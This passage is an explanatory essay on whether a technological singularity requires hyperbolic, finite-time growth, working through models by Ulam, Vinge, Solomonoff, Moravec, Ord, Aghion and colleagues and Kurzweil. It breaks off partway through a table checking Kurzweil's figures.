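# Does accelerating technology have to grow hyperbolically before the future becomes unpredictable?

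## Growth curves, singularities and what "unpredictable" can mean

The technological singularity is a supposed break in human history, caused by accelerating technology, after which events would be impossible for anyone living before it to predict. Writers on the subject agree on little else. Some expect the break when a growth curve reaches infinity, some when change becomes fast enough, and some when machines smarter than people take over inventing.

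The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. He wrote that this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave only this one undated sentence to the conversation. Ulam put other sayings of von Neumann's in quotation marks on the same page, but not this one, so the phrase may be von Neumann's own or Ulam's summary.

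In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Read literally, von Neumann's word implies some quantity heading for infinity on a definite date, but his adjective "essential" makes that reading less certain. Mathematicians call a point where a function just goes to infinity a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit at all, not even an infinite one. Von Neumann knew the difference, but we can't tell from one reported sentence whether he meant anything by it. In that sentence he is talking about human affairs not going on as before, and he makes no claim about forecasting.

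Does such a break require growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, or would slower growth be enough? That depends on what is growing, how it grows, and what "unpredictable" means.

### Level and pace

Discussions of accelerating progress tend to confuse the level of technology with its pace. The level is how much technology or capability there is at a given date, and the pace is how much each year adds to it. In a car, the odometer shows the level and the speedometer shows the pace.

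Progress accelerates whenever its pace rises, which can happen in different ways. Under linear acceleration, the pace rises by the same amount every year, and the level grows as the square of time, like the distance a dropped stone has fallen. Under exponential growth, the pace rises in proportion to the level, so the level doubles in a fixed number of years. Under hyperbolic growth, the pace rises faster still, and the level goes to infinity as time approaches a particular date, t*. All three fit Ulam's description of "ever accelerating progress", but only hyperbolic growth has a singularity.

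### One equation, four curves

A single equation covers all these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level and dA/dt is the pace. The constant k sets the pace at the start, and the exponent p is how strongly the existing level helps to produce more. If p is 0, existing technology doesn't help and the pace never changes. If p is 1, doubling the level doubles the pace. If p is 2, doubling the level quadruples it. Economists have long used equations of this type for the growth of knowledge. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this equation to model AI systems that help to build better AI systems. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for the exponent instead of p.

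To solve the equation, gather everything containing A on one side and integrate. For any p other than 1, and with A = 1 at the start, the result is

A^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)kt

With p = 0, A grows linearly, as A = 1 + kt. With p = 1/2, the square root of A grows linearly, so A = (1 + kt/2)², which is linear acceleration. With p = 2, the reciprocal of A falls linearly, as 1/A = 1 − kt, and A becomes infinite when the reciprocal reaches zero at t* = 1/k. For every p above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time, t* = 1/((p−1)k). The case p = 1 needs separate treatment because 1 − p is zero, and its solution is the exponential A = e^(kt).

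All four curves start at level 1 and initially grow by 7% a year, so k = 0.07. They differ only in p, which doesn't affect the initial pace because 1 raised to any power is 1.

| Growth | p | Level after t years | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 + 0.07t | 1.35 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Linear acceleration | 1/2 | (1 + 0.035t)² | 1.38 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
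| Exponential | 1 | e^(0.07t) | 1.42 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1/(1 − 0.07t) | 1.54 | 3.3 | 50 | no value |

After five years, the curves are so close that anyone who measures technology with an error of 10% would struggle to tell one from the next. At year 10, the hyperbolic level is 3.3, about two-thirds above the exponential one, which is a large gap but would not mean a radically different world. The hyperbolic level then reaches 50 at year 14 and becomes infinite at year 14.3. For year 20 the formula gives −2.5, which has no meaning as a level of technology.

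The difference comes from the doubling times. The exponential level doubles every 9.9 years. The hyperbolic level first doubles in 7.1 years, then in 3.6, then in 1.8, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these doublings take 14.3 years in total, so they all fit in before t*.

A curve with a singularity is not always much faster than an exponential. With the same start and p set to 1.1, the singularity at t* is 143 years away, and at year 20 the level is 4.5, against 4.1 for the exponential. Whether a formula ever reaches infinity is a separate question from how fast the world is changing now, and much of the argument about the singularity conflates the two.

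Growth can outrun every exponential without being hyperbolic. The wider class, super-exponential growth, includes any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, whether or not it ends in a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on. The level then follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Starting from 1, it passes 1,300 after a year and three trillion after two, but it is finite at every date because the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce such a curve, because any solution that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity in finite time. Someone working only with this equation will therefore wrongly take rising growth rates as proof of a coming singularity.

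Some economists have ruled out singular growth in advance. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a paper on growth theory that requires that knowledge not become infinite in finite time and not have been zero at any finite date in the past. Only exponential growth meets both conditions. An exponent above 1 breaks the first, and an exponent below 1 breaks the second. In the table, the linear curve stood at zero 14.3 years before the start, and the linearly accelerating one 28.6 years before.

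Sandberg disagrees, and he seems to be right. The conditions make sense only if a model has to hold for all time, and few useful models have to. A formula that predicts infinity in year 14.3 may describe years 0 to 13 very well, until a factor it leaves out becomes important.

### An exponential has no knee

On a chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long while and then turns sharply upward, and people like to place the present day at the bend, or "knee". The bend belongs to the chart. To see why, shift the curve in time by s years:

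e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

Moving along an exponential curve is the same as multiplying it by a constant. At continuous 7% growth, moving ten years along multiplies everything by 2.01. Plotted over a century, the curve climbs from 1 to about 1,100 and appears to take off somewhere after year 70. Plotted over two centuries, it reaches 1.2 million, the whole first century looks flat, and the apparent take-off moves to some time after year 170. People living on the curve would notice no change in their situation at either date, because at every point the level is about twice what it was ten years earlier and half what it will be ten years later.

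A hyperbola has a special date, t*, and redrawing the axes does not move it. People living through hyperbolic growth could work out that date from their current growth rate. For p = 2, the growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so the time remaining is one divided by the growth rate. Growth starts at 7% a year, with 14.3 years left. By year 10 it has reached 23% a year, with 4.3 years left.

The simplest mathematical reason for connecting the singularity with hyperbolic growth is that a hyperbolic curve itself determines a date for the break, while an exponential curve does not. An exponential curve may still have a significant date, such as the year when machines become good enough to do a certain job, but that date is significant because of facts about the job, not the shape of the curve.

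### How the choice of scale matters

The shape of a growth curve depends on the units, and "the level of technology" has no units of its own, though the discussion so far has treated it as if it did.

Ord's example is chess programs, which people sometimes say improve only linearly because they gain a roughly steady number of Elo points a year. The same progress is exponential on a more basic scale of playing strength, where the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths, because Elo is a logarithm of that strength. On the usual Elo scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. Ord doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which scale is the natural one, and that doubt seems well placed for general intelligence, where nobody has agreed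 even on what to measure.

Switching from one reasonable scale to another can change whether progress counts as "linear" or "exponential", and even whether it is accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve in the table becomes a straight line, and linear acceleration becomes a curve that slows down.

A finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure. The logarithm of the hyperbolic level grows far more slowly than the level itself, and is 3.9 at year 14, when the level is 50. But if a quantity passes every finite bound before t*, so does its logarithm, and so does the logarithm of that. Replacing a measure with its logarithm changes nearly everything in the table except whether there is a singularity and when it occurs.

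This holds only between scales that both have no upper limit. Suppose an engineer measures a machine by its mean time between failures, and this time goes to infinity at t*. A colleague instead records the percentage of tasks the machine gets right. The colleague's curve stays finite, reaching 100% at t* and stopping there. Ord borrows the term *coordinate singularity* from physics for a singularity that comes from the way of measuring. The standard example is the edge of a black hole, where the formulas of 1916 gave infinities that physicists took decades to recognise as an effect of their coordinates. Ord calls a singularity *essential* if no change of measure removes it, which is another possible meaning of von Neumann's adjective.

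An infinity on a chart can therefore be harmless. Before drawing conclusions from one, people need to know what would be true of the world if the measure became infinite.

### What writers have meant by "singularity"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did most to popularize the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman intelligence. He also credited the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. By 1993 the word already covered at least two ideas, and Vinge added a claim about knowledge, that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded".

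Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on these ideas, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list in September 1998. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were using "singularity" for three separate claims: that technological change will become extremely fast, so that the curve of progress looks almost vertical; that superintelligence, meaning minds much more capable than human ones, will emerge; and that what follows is unpredictable.

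The division is useful because any of the three claims can be true without the others. A superintelligence might arrive but transform the world slowly, because it has to run experiments and build factories. Change might be extremely fast but still follow a course people had foreseen. The future may also be hard to predict without any new technology, as it is during a political revolution. Much of the disagreement over whether "the singularity" will happen arises because people mean different claims by the term.

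Later writers drew the lines in nearly the same places. The LessWrong Wiki records a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who spoke of three schools: accelerating change, which he linked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; the event horizon, linked with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, linked with Good. Sandberg credits Bostrom with noting these groupings first, but his own list is longer. It has nine meanings:

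- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells became animals
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down
- infinite progress in finite time

An inflexion point is close to the opposite of growth to infinity, yet both are called a "singularity". Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He also complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

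### Four senses of "unpredictable"

Bostrom's third claim needs more explanation than the other two. He had raised one difficulty with it in an earlier mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo* (Bostrom, 1997), replying to someone who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He objected that this definition makes the singularity depend on who is looking and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if change were immensely fast and computing power were exploding. His objection is a good one, because "unpredictable" always means unpredictable to someone, using some method, for some purpose. People use the word for at least four different failures of prediction.

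The future may be unpredictable in the sense that the extrapolated formula stops having a value at some date. For example, a driver stuck in a traffic jam still has sixty kilometres to go and wants to arrive by noon. The average speed required is sixty divided by the hours left: 60 km/h at 11:00, 120 km/h at 11:30 and 3,600 km/h at 11:59. At noon the formula has no value, though time continues and the driver is simply late. The required speed follows a hyperbola, and this is the only sense of "unpredictable" that requires a finite-time singularity by definition. The failure is in the forecasting method, and another method may work well.

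The future can also be unpredictable because the range of likely outcomes is very wide. Nobody can say within a factor of five what a particular house will sell for in forty years. Every formula for house prices gives an answer for that year, but small uncertainties in the inputs produce answers too far apart to be useful.

A forecast can also be correct but come too late to act on, as when computing tomorrow's weather takes two days. This kind of unpredictability depends on how fast events move compared with the people who have to respond to them, so someone with faster tools or a shorter chain of command may be able to predict what others cannot.

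Finally, people might be unable to understand the outcome even if someone described it to them. More notice would not help them, just as it would not help a dog on the way to the vet. *Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list post, contrasts this with ordinary failures of foresight. According to the post, people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, but Vinge is worried about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". Vinge's own statement that year was milder. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a reply that Hanson passed on to the list, Vinge (1998) held that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which leaves room for people to understand some of what comes.

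## The case that only growth to infinity makes a real singularity

On the strictest view, a technological singularity is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a date t* at which the growth curve goes to infinity and after which it can't be extrapolated. An exponential curve has a value for every date, however distant, so anyone who trusts the curve can read off next year's level and prepare for it. Exponential progress may be exhausting or dangerous to live through, but on this view calling it a singularity uses the term too loosely, because extrapolation never has to stop.

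The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made this case in 1997 on a Principia Cybernetica Web page, *The Socio-technological Singularity*. He describes scientific discovery as doubling about every 15 years. Better communication speeds discovery up, so the doubling period gets shorter. If that period falls to zero on some date, an infinite amount of knowledge appears in a finite time. Heylighen defines a singularity as "the point where mathematical modelling breaks down", much as a computer returns an error message when asked to divide one by zero. Every extrapolation from present understanding would then become meaningless.

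The argument from doubling periods is better treated as Heylighen's own, though he presents it as what Vinge "would argue". Vinge's 1993 essay contains no quantitative model, as Sandberg points out, and the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) complains that Vinge never took up von Neumann's hint of a mathematical singularity.

The strict view also has a gap. Doubling times can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, as they do on the curve e^(0.05t²), so the view needs a reason why they would shrink fast enough to add up to a finite time.

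### Machines that do the research

Ray Solomonoff, who studied the mathematics of inductive inference, found such a reason in computing. In the mid-1980s, the cost of computing power was halving about every four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen to that rate once machines could do computer science as well as people. He assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists. When artificial computer scientists become as numerous as human ones, the community has doubled, and costs halve in two years instead of four. The same money then buys more artificial researchers, who bring the next halving sooner.

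He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = bc

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and b is 0.173, the value that makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. Together the equations give

dc/dt = b(c² − 1)/2 + R

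Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, so that R = 1, Solomonoff calculates that this happens after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1. Exact integration makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier.

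Solomonoff did not expect an infinite research community. He wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He admitted that he had only a faith based on past performance when it came to technologies nobody had yet discovered. He still thought it very likely, in his main scenario with R = 0.1, that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. His equation has the community reaching ten times its starting size about 14 months before the infinity and a hundred times only about six weeks before, so the hundredfold growth requires the equation to stay roughly right almost to the end.

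Ord reduces the idea to a sum. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

At every stage, the time left equals the length of the doubling that has just ended. After two years there are two left, after three years there is one left, and after three and a half there is half a year left. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of year 4. Heylighen's doubling period does reach zero here, because the research makes the researchers themselves faster.

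### How much speeding up is enough

In that series the machines double in speed every time. The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how much weaker the effect could be and still produce a singularity. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models computers as producing knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and knowledge as making computers more powerful. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by some factor. That gave a singularity, but he judged the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them.

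Moravec then weakened the assumption. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it grows as the square of knowledge, the singularity returns. The square is plausible because it follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Moravec was surprised that so mild an assumption was enough.

Adding up waiting times shows why. Call the amount of knowledge W. In the linear case, gaining one more unit takes about 1/W of a year, so the total time is roughly

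1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly, reaching 2.9 after ten terms and 14.4 after a million, but it eventually passes every number, so infinite knowledge takes infinite time. In the quadratic case, each unit of knowledge takes about 1/W² of a year, where W is the amount of knowledge so far. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 1.65, so knowledge becomes infinite in less than twenty months.

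Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any power above 1 in the growth equation, not just the square, is enough to produce a singularity.

Hal Finney doubted that real research would meet even this condition. In a November 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, he objected that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because he expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

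The growth theory that Ord takes from the economist Charles Jones includes both of Finney's worries in one formula. The pace of new ideas is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β is above 0, because the easy ideas are found first. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology can't grow even exponentially, because the power of A, 1 − β, is below 1.

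The calculation changes if AI does the research. If A measures how efficiently the AI uses its computers, research labour equals the stock of computers multiplied by A. Substituting this for L, with the stock of computers held fixed, raises the power of A to 1 + λ − β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the power is 1.3 and the model has a singularity, but swapping the two values reduces the power to 0.7 and removes the singularity. Finney's friction alone therefore does not settle whether the model has a singularity. That requires λ to be larger than β, and only measurement can show whether it is.

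Even then, as Ord remarks, only the quantity of AI labour explodes. The model leaves out any gain in each AI system's intelligence.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

The computer industry's output could become infinite without the whole economy's output doing so. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered both a growth explosion and what might limit it. Economists of AI have adopted their terms, which Trammell and Korinek define in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit as time goes to infinity, but output is finite at every date, as on the curve e^(0.05t²). In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time, as on a hyperbola. A steady exponential is neither, because its growth rate is constant. On the strict view, only a Type II explosion is a singularity.

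Aghion and colleagues derive infinite intelligence by assuming that an AI system improves itself at a rate equal to its own ability raised to a power above 1, which is again hyperbolic growth. Infinite output is harder to derive, because production also needs physical work, and an economy cannot replace all of that work with thinking.

Suppose that a new drug takes five years of thought followed by five years of clinical trials. An infinitely fast mind would eliminate the thinking time, but the trials would still take five years. This singularity in thought would double a laboratory's output, from one drug every ten years to two. Aghion and colleagues make the same point by noting that machine calculation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated and may have slowed.

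A superintelligence might remove the physical bottlenecks too, by inventing faster trials and better factories. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, output follows intelligence to infinity. But that version assumes that intelligence can overcome every physical constraint, and a firm limit on even one essential task is enough to prevent the singularity in output. They add that the supply of undiscovered ideas may be the limit, in which case AI would get better at finding ideas without increasing the number left to find. Incentives might also fail if each invention makes the last one worthless almost at once, because nobody would earn anything from the human part of the research and that work would decline.

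### The blow-up condition

In all these models, the pace is a power of the level, or something close to it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord drops that assumption and lets the pace be any positive function of the level, f(A). He then asks which functions lead to a singularity.

The method is the one a driver uses to estimate a journey. The time for each kilometre is one divided by the speed over that kilometre, and the journey time is the sum. A driver whose speed rises quickly enough with distance could cover an infinite road in a finite time. For technology the "distance" is the level A and the "speed" is f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

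t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The level reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if the integral converges, meaning it has a finite value. Ord calls convergence the *blow-up condition*.

With this test he can find growth that is faster than any exponential but has no singularity. His example is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also goes to infinity with A, though extremely slowly. The table compares this case with neighbouring cases, all starting from a level of e (about 2.7) to keep the arithmetic simple.

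| Pace f(A) | Time to reach a million | Time to reach 10^100 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8 | 229 | never |
| A log A | 2.6 | 5.4 | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If the level A grows at the rate A log A, it passes 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, less than three time units after it passes a million, but it remains finite on every date. If the logarithm is squared, the level reaches infinity at time 1. Moravec had found a nearly identical pair of equations in 2003, and Ord pursued the question much further.

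Ord suggests how the formula A log A might arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size. The total pace is then proportional to A log A. He later discovered that Kurzweil had argued for the same formula in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, partly because it avoids infinity. The formula falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. A little duplication of effort would bring growth back below this range, and a slightly stronger benefit from size would make it reach infinity. If there were no other exceptions, the old rule that growth faster than exponential means a coming singularity would be nearly right.

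### Why fixed steps never reach infinity

In a differential equation, every improvement takes effect at once. In hyperbolic growth, each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next, infinitely many times before t*. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone again. With AI, engineers or machines have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor, so the jumps may be months or years apart.

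Take the rule that each generation adds the square of the current level. In continuous time, starting from 1, this rule gives infinity at t = 1. In steps of one unit each, the levels are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

At t = 1, when the continuous formula gives infinity, the level calculated in discrete steps is 2. The number of digits roughly doubles with each later step, so growth is far faster than exponential. Every level is still finite, because a finite number plus its square is finite and only finitely many steps come before any given date. The same argument holds for a cube or a much faster-growing function in place of the square.

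The same argument applies to Ord's measure that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, if the feedback cycle behind it always takes a month.

Super-exponential growth without a singularity was a narrow exception in continuous models, but when growth happens in fixed time steps, it never reaches a singularity, even if it is super-exponential. Heylighen's picture of doubling times that fall to zero therefore needs correcting. In the list above, the level multiplies by 2, then 3, then 7, then 43 in equal time steps, so the time per doubling falls towards zero. Shrinking doubling times therefore cannot establish that a singularity is coming. Whether one is coming depends on the *generation time*, Ord's term for the time one trip round the feedback loop takes.

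### The singularity theorem

Solomonoff's machines escape this argument because their generations get shorter. Ord works out how much shorter they have to get. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive trips round the loop. His theorem is that the level has a singularity if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains in level from the successive trips add up to infinity

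If the trip times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to an infinite level. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish before a fixed date, and the level grows past every bound by then.

Ord calls the requirement on generation times the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many stages to cross a stadium. Moravec encountered the same threshold. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … are just too long to satisfy the condition, and times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … are short enough.

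Meeting one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits when the fourth trip ends at about t = 2.1. There is still no singularity, because the generation times shrink too slowly.

In his opposite example, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to the level. These trips get shorter very slightly faster, and each adds less than the one before. This process does have a singularity, at about t = 100.6. At t = 100, just over half a time unit before it becomes infinite, the level has gained only about 515 after more than 10^220 trips. Anyone living with this process would find it dull until the very end, while the first process would be incomprehensible almost from the start.

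These examples clarify the strict view, which says a singularity takes infinitely many rounds of improvement within a finite time. They also weaken it, because that property has almost nothing to do with how fast things change over any period people might live through. If we care about singularities because they make the future hard to foresee, the dull process is a poor candidate for the only one that counts.

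Both conditions concern the whole infinite run of generations, so no finite record can show whether they hold. Generations may stop getting shorter after a fast start, or collapse towards zero length after a slow one. Ord concludes that measurements of accelerating returns should count as limited evidence for a coming singularity. Calculating a date for t* from today's growth rate assumes that the curve will stay hyperbolic, which the data up to today cannot guarantee.

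### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research are slow by nature. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Other loops, such as rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, take seconds. But a model that kept redesigning its tools but never changed itself would probably soon run out of improvements. These fast loops are a small part of the work, and the slow loops limit how quickly the rest can proceed.

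Even a short minimum doubling time prevents the singularity. Suppose the doubling times follow the series of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, but can't fall below a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months, or about 3.9 years. Without the minimum, the sixth would take about three weeks. Instead, it and every later doubling take a month.

| Doublings completed | Level | Months needed, no floor | Months needed, one-month floor |
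|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 47.9996 | 58.5 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | just under 48 | 71.5 |

The two histories are identical up to month 46.5. At month 48 the original series reaches infinity, while the series with a floor has reached 64 and is halfway through its next doubling. The series with a floor then grows exponentially, doubling every month, which multiplies its level by 4,096 (2^12) every year. By the end of the sixth year its level is above a billion, compared with 8 if every doubling had taken two years.

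On the strict view, the billionfold rise in six years is not a singularity, because the formula still gives a finite value for the seventh year and every year after it. That follows from the definition, but it is hard to see how knowing this would help someone living in the sixth year.

Growth after the floor is reached depends heavily on how long the floor is. If each generation still doubles the level, a floor of six months gives a fourfold rise each year, while a floor of one week gives a several quadrillion-fold rise. Even a month is optimistic for chips, since a new generation may need a new manufacturing method, but it is easier to imagine for software. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth after the floor would be linear.

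Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. At the start people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. This is the only super-exponential phase, and it ends when the generation time can fall no further. Growth is then exponential again, but much faster, until the level of AI nears a ceiling and flattens out. A shortage of training data or the physical limits of silicon chips could impose a ceiling far below the limit of intelligence itself.

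Ord adds that none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made human research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### When nothing can become infinite

Physicists and economists answer this case by saying that nothing in the world becomes infinite, so a singularity in a growth formula can only be a mistake. One of the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* published in 1998 argues that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that real systems always contain such a term.

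Strictly speaking, the premise is false. If a machine stops making mistakes, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, and nothing else in the world has to change.

Ord sees the same possibility in a common measure of AI progress, the *time horizon* used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly. It also would not shorten the generations of AI research, because the infinite quantity would be a duration, not a speed. These harmless cases are a problem for the strict view because they suggest that a measure can reach infinity without a real singularity, as it could for a machine that sorted parcels flawlessly.

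Defenders of the strict view have a better reply for quantities that cannot become infinite, such as the number of researchers or the output of the economy. They agree that these quantities will never reach infinity, and say that this is why a prediction of infinity is informative. A formula that gives infinity at t* has to fail before t*, so some factor it leaves out must dominate by then. Solomonoff read his own equations this way. Sandberg compares them with theories of gravity, in which singularities mark the limits of the theory without making it useless elsewhere. He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

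A worked case shows how good the warning can be. Take the hyperbolic curve that starts at level 1 with growth of 7% a year and becomes infinite at year 14.3. Now add a resistive term that stops growth at a level of 1,000:

dA/dt = 0.07A² × (1 − A/1000)

For most of its course, the new curve is almost indistinguishable from the pure hyperbola. It reaches 50 at year 14.06 instead of year 14. It passes 500 less than a month after t*, and by year 14.4 it is above 900 and flattening out. The new curve never becomes infinite, but the upheaval still comes within a few weeks of the date given by the hyperbola, so dismissing that formula as unphysical would have meant losing an excellent forecast.

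The warning is this good only when the ceiling is high. With a ceiling of 3 instead of 1,000, the yearly gain never exceeds twice its starting value, and t* passes without upheaval.

The reply also changes what the strict view claims. In a finite world every exponential must fail too, since it would eventually outgrow any limit. A hyperbola must fail by a specific date, which is probably the best argument for reserving the word "singularity" for such curves. But the failure of one formula by a specific date does not by itself limit prediction. Anyone who knew the resistive term in the worked case could compute the level for year 20 as easily as for year 10.

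The deadline is also only as reliable as the data behind it. Heylighen himself warned that different variables, or different stretches of data, may give different dates or none. He described a chart by Peter Peeters that plots about a dozen fundamental discoveries by how long each took to be put to practical use. The delays shrink along a line that reaches zero in the year 2000, yet discoveries still take years to be put to use. Peeters had used similar lines to "predict" the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, though the Second World War did not fit.

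## The case that fast but finite change is enough

Ray Kurzweil's singularity involves only finite growth. He expects technology to keep growing exponentially until it changes too fast for ordinary people to follow. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called this "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but added that it is not a mathematical rupture, because growth rates stay finite. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, worded the claim more carefully. He wrote that before the middle of this century, growth will be finite but so steep that its effects will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to "unenhanced biological humanity", meaning people who have not merged their minds with machines.

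The qualification about unenhanced people matters because Kurzweil's break depends on both the pace of change and the people who have to live with it, so the same events can be a break for some people and not for others. He considers it difficult but not impossible to see past the break, and he makes many predictions in the same chapter about what follows it.

In *The Spike* (1997), the Australian writer Damien Broderick gave a similar idea a more modest name, based on the shape of an exponential curve on a graph of progress. He took Vinge to mean only that after some date nobody will be able to anticipate new technologies with confidence. He reported estimates of around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and warned that both the date and the steepness of the curve were uncertain.

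### How fast Kurzweil thinks change will be

Kurzweil measures progress by what he calls the paradigm-shift rate, the pace at which people replace one basic technical approach with another. He estimates that it doubles every ten years. By his 2005 figures, the whole twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The next hundred years' worth would take 25 calendar years, and the twenty-first century as a whole would bring about 20,000 years' worth.

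These figures are easy to check. If the pace is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles smoothly every ten years, the progress made in the next t years is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1)

If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, 100 years of progress at the initial rate takes 29.9 years, not the 25 Kurzweil gives. His other two figures are too high for smooth doubling, but all three are correct if you apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade.

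| Quantity | Kurzweil | Smooth doubling | End-of-decade pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the pace of 2000 | 20 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Calendar years needed for the next century of progress | 25 | 29.9 | 25 |
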